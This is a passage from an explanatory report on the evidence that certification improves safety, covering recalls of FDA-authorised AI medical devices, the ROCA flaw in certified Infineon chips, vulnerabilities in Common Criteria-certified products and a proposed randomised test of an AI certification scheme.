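Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 authorised AI devices with the recall records in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors. A recall doesn't always take a device off the market, because the maker can sometimes correct the fault with a software update.

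About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through 510(k). Part of the difference may arise because the FDA had authorised many of the AI devices only recently, and a device that has been on sale for a year can't yet have been recalled in its fifth. But the first year still looks unusually risky in the researchers' estimates that allow for this: makers recalled 3.4 per cent of devices in their first year and 8.2 per cent within five years.

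Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. Publicly traded companies may also sell more devices, and more users will find more faults.

Recalls are a flawed measure of safety because they depend on somebody noticing a fault and acting on it, as well as on the fault existing. If two makers sell equally flawed X-ray software and only one checks how it performs in hospitals, the maker that checks will have the worse recall record.

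A newer study shows how much other differences between devices can matter. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Makers had recalled 7.8 per cent of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that a clinical performance study cuts the risk of recall by two thirds.

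Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7 per cent chance of a recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9 per cent if it didn't. Both estimates had wide ranges of uncertainty, which overlapped heavily. Hardware was one feature that mattered more. Makers had recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1 per cent of stand-alone software.

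Having a clinical study can also mean very little. The same list of devices had appeared in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025). Of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study, only four had published details of the study's design.

Ren and colleagues found that the most common problems reported for recalled devices concerned use, such as people not using the device as its maker expected. Twelve of the 43 recalled devices had such reports. A test on stored images would miss these problems because it doesn't show how people use the software at work.

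Few companies have tested whether their AI medical devices help patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial, and only three of those devices had a trial whose main outcome was one such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

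These counts are probably too low. The researchers found trials mainly by following links in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed trials that began after a device went on sale. But they found trials for only three of the 1,059 radiology devices, so they would have had to miss a great many for trials to be common.

The FDA had authorised every device in these American studies, so the studies cannot show whether authorisation makes AI devices safer. They do suggest that authorised devices vary a good deal, and that a hospital should ask what evidence the FDA saw.

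### A flaw in certified chips

Security certification has a longer record. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, operating systems and network equipment. An accredited laboratory checks the product against a list of security requirements, and a national scheme issues the certificate. Evaluation Assurance Levels, from 1 to 7, indicate how thorough the check was. Getting a certificate can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

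In 2017 researchers found a serious flaw in certified chips made by Infineon, a German manufacturer. The chips produced keys for RSA, a widely used form of encryption. Each key starts with two very large, secret prime numbers. Their product is public, and the encryption is secure only as long as nobody can work out the primes from it.

Infineon's software chose the primes by a shortcut that gave them a recognisable structure, which an attacker could use to recover them. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *ROCA*, estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost $40 to $80, and a 2,048-bit key $20,000 to $40,000. They confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought there could be 100 to 1,000 times as many.

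The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified at level 5 with some additional requirements. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* adds that its security chip for PCs, which used the same method, held a level 4 certificate. The researchers found the flaw by studying the statistics of many keys, without needing to take apart a chip or its software. Evaluators could have done the same, but evidently they didn't and weren't required to.

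Certificates also helped the flaw spread unnoticed, because makers build certified products out of other certified products. An ID card's certificate may rely on the certificate of the chip inside it. In June 2017 a notice to EU governments named two affected products. Estonia's ID cards used a certified chip that the notice had not named but that had the same faulty software. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before elections in which people could vote online with those cards.

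### Known flaws in certified security products

For *sec-certs* (2023), Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues wrote a program that reads the public documents behind every Common Criteria certificate and searches for the products in the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. It found at least one vulnerability for 88 of 1,631 active certificates (about 5 per cent) and 274 of 3,725 archived ones (about 7 per cent).

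The true shares are probably higher. The program could match only 684 certificates to an entry in the database's list of products, and more than half of those had a known vulnerability. That share is no better an estimate for all certified products, because a product is often added to the list when somebody reports a flaw in it. Smart-card makers seldom report flaws through this database. Some matches are also wrong, or concern a part of the product that the certificate didn't cover.

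About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified, so the evaluators may have had no way of knowing about them. The other 41 per cent were already public. Some makers may have fixed these before the evaluation, but not all did. One maker did not fix three of them until three years after certification.

Some certificates left out the most likely route of attack. Janovsky and colleagues describe a network camera that was certified on the assumption that attackers couldn't connect anything to its local network. That assumption wouldn't hold on an ordinary office network, so the certificate wouldn't apply if a buyer used the camera there.

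Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They left out smart cards because so few of their flaws reach the database. Among the remaining products, those with higher levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, with a correlation of −0.28 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none). The assurance level had practically no relationship to the number of vulnerabilities.

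The stricter evaluation may have caught the worst flaws. But makers also seek different levels for different kinds of product, and a simple device that does one job may reach a high level easily and have little that could go badly wrong. The study doesn't compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, so it can't show whether certification reduces vulnerabilities.

### What buyers and governments can conclude

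In the United States, a buyer could reasonably expect fewer injuries at a factory with an OHSAS 18001 certificate than at a similar factory without one. In Denmark, a buyer could expect fewer severe accidents at a certified factory, though perhaps only because safer workplaces apply for certification. These differences are averages, so a buyer could not be confident that a particular certified factory was safer.

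A government that wants to make certificates compulsory has less evidence to rely on. The American estimate of a 20 per cent reduction, even if correct, comes from companies that volunteered. Companies required by law to join a scheme may do only what they need to pass.

The evidence doesn't yet let a buyer conclude that certified AI fails less often than similar uncertified AI. The European surveys count published research, and the American studies compare authorised devices with one another, so neither makes that comparison. The security record gives a buyer reason to keep looking for faults after a product has passed, even at a high level of assurance.

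The association that owns the X-ray scheme could run a randomised test. If more companies applied than its certifiers could handle, it could draw lots to decide who went first. A year later, it could run every applicant's software on the same new images and compare the first group's results with those of the companies still waiting. It would have to include companies in the first group that failed the audit, because leaving them out would reintroduce selection bias.
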